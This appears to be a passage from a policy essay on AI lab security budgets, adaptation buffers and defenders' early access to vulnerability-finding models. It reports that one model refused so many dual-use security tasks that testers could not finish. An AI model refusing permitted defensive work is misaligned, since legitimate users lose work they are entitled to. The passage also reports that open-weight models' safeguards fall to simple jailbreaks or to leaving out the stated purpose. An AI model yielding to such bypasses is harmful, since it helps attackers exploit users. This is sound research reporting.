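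Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a more cautious version of this argument. Their example of a method that carries over into later models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole the technique before it was published would not have gained a usable model, but could have made all its later models much more useful.

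The main objection is that secrets are so hard to contain that the burden of protecting them may outweigh the benefit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels for secrets to match RAND's levels for weights. The first two add little to normal good practice. At the third, a company divides its research into compartments and monitors employees for signs of theft. At the fourth, it restricts international travel, requires staff to report relationships and bans AI coding assistants that run outside its own systems. At the fifth, nobody works remotely on the protected research, and some staff may have to live on site.

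If strict compartments slow a laboratory's research by 10%, it loses 1.2 months of progress every year, or a year per decade. If a typical leak would bring a rival four months closer, the compartments are worthwhile only if they prevent at least three such leaks a decade. That seems plausible for a company with several major secrets and a determined state trying to steal them, but less plausible for one whose methods are mostly public.

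Weights reveal some of the methods behind them, so a company that wants to keep its methods secret has to secure its weights as well. It can still choose different security levels for the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

### Adaptation buffers

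Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubts that either kind of secrecy can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argued that society should not rely mainly on keeping such capabilities away from terrorists and other malicious people. She would concentrate on using the "adaptation buffer", which The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. Defenders can use that time to fix software, for instance, or to get better at detecting attacks.

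Falling costs support this view, because governments trying to stop the spread would have to watch more groups, and smaller ones, each year. Toner calls adaptation both more realistic and less authoritarian. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

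Nuclear weapons are the usual example of successful control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controlling them took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. They limit who can train a frontier model, but a criminal who wants to run a downloaded model can rent enough of them for a few hours. Toner said in an interview with the podcaster Wiblin that there was very little clarity about the goal of American export controls on chips, which makes it hard to tell whether they are succeeding.

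The most serious objection to relying on preparation is that many defenders are slow. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI gives the example of a ransomware gang that can change its tactics in a week when a hospital can't. For some threats, such as new biological weapons, even a buffer of several years might be too short. Preparation also depends on keeping the model's weights secret. If someone steals a model a month after its makers first demonstrate it and posts the weights online, the buffer lasts one month, however well defenders planned to use it.

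### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing tested this approach by giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

Firefox is the best-documented case. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to the new model and to much better techniques for directing models and filtering out their false alarms.

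Mozilla has the staff to fix hundreds of bugs in a month and can send updates to its users automatically. The maker of a hospital scanner may be able to do neither. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer most people became, since a flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it.

Fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update reaches users and work out which flaw it repairs. The delay between the fix becoming public and the update reaching users is called the patch gap. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 working attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. At the time, few attackers had access to a model that good.

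By October, anyone could download a model that could write working browser exploits. In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 compromised six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*). The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who merely visited a malicious page. Each attack took at most 48 hours, and the fastest took 12.

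The cost of about $1,000 per attack doesn't include setup. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, or at least $17,000 per version. An attacker would have to do some of the same work but could reuse it on later versions. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, previously unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder.

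Epoch spent about $100,000 more trying to compromise Chrome and failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because an attempt with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

These results make fast updates an important part of preparation. If a fix becomes public a week before the update that contains it, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to exploit the flaw has at least five days in which every user is exposed. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Otherwise, a programme like Glasswing, which produces hundreds of fixes a month, would give attackers hundreds of clues about flaws that users can't yet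 patch.

### Safeguards on open-weight models

Epoch's researchers described their work to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, and it never refused. Other testers have had similar experiences with open-weight models. UK AISI was "largely unimpeded" by safeguards in its hacking tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, but complied after a few retries. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

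In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But when ten tasks asked it to build an attack on a known flaw and stated no malicious purpose, it refused none of them, so an attacker can simply leave out the purpose. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

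SaferAI got a worse result in biology, where GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web. The difference may come from the tasks themselves, since SaferAI chose ones with both legitimate and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of SaferAI's hacking tasks that the testers couldn't finish. Such refusals protect well against attackers, but they would also hinder defenders with legitimate requests. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

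Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for a competitor, but their result agrees with the government tests of earlier models. The research group FAR.AI also found hundreds of jailbreaks for two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on almost any request. The developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, but nobody can update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

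All these tests measure how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts alone, without altering its weights. In September 2026, the blogger jyn noted in *a year to fix security* that people could already download copies of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, with the refusals removed.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work, as Axios reported, and planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, according to Baptista and Chen. That delay gives Firefox, which updates weekly, time for only two updates. Defenders should probably assume that, from the day an open-weight model is released, attackers can make it do anything it is capable of.

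### Dividing one laboratory's budget

Suppose a laboratory has just released a model that rivals will match in six months. It has also finished an internal model, a generation ahead, that it will release in six months and rivals will match six months after that. With ordinary security, a hostile state could steal either model and have it running in two months.

Keeping the public model's weights secret then preserves 4 months of lead over that state (6 − 2), and keeping the internal model's weights secret preserves 10 months (12 − 2). If rivals match each model L months after its release, the preserved leads are L − 2 and L + 4 months.

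| Rivals' lag after release (months) | Lead preserved, public model (months) | Lead preserved, internal model (months) | How long the internal model's security must hold (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 18 | 16 | 22 | 24 |

The next table shows a suggested split of the laboratory's spending in each case. The shares are rough judgements and exclude the cost of basic security for everything.

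| Where the money goes | Two-month lag (%) | Six-month lag (%) | Eighteen-month lag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model's weights | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Public model's weights | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Research secrets and staff | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| API | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Preparation | 35 | 20 | 10 |

With a six-month lag, the internal model's weights should get the largest share of security effort because their theft would harm the laboratory most. They are also easier to isolate than the public model's weights because customers don't need access to them. The laboratory could move them to a separate network, give fewer people access and limit outgoing data. It should aim for SL4, because its opponent is a state and it couldn't finish an SL5 facility within the 12 months that matter. Spending on API security protects only the public model until the internal model is released.

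The preparation money would pay for trusted defenders to use the internal model now. This would give them 12 months before rivals match it, rather than the six they would have if they had to wait for the release. Each outside organisation with access is another possible source of leaks, so the laboratory should start with a few whose software many people depend on.

If the lag is only two months, extra security for the public model's weights gains nothing against this state. Preparation becomes urgent, because defenders who wait for a release have two months before rivals catch up. With early access to the internal model, they have eight months.

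With an eighteen-month lag, both models are well worth stealing, and security has to hold for two years, which is long enough for special buildings to start being worth the investment. How the laboratory should divide its money also depends on why its rivals are so far behind. If they lack its methods, a single leak could wipe out much of the lead, so protecting secrets should get even more than a quarter of the money. If they lack chips, they couldn't make full use of the methods, so protecting the weights should come first. Defenders can work at a steadier pace, so preparation needs a smaller share each year.

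The answer also depends on whom the laboratory fears. Suppose it mainly fears criminals, who would need about a year to get hold of stolen weights. With a six-month lag, rivals would match the internal model just as the criminals obtained it. If one of those rivals published its weights, secrecy would not have delayed the criminals, and the laboratory would do better to move much of its weight-security money into preparation.
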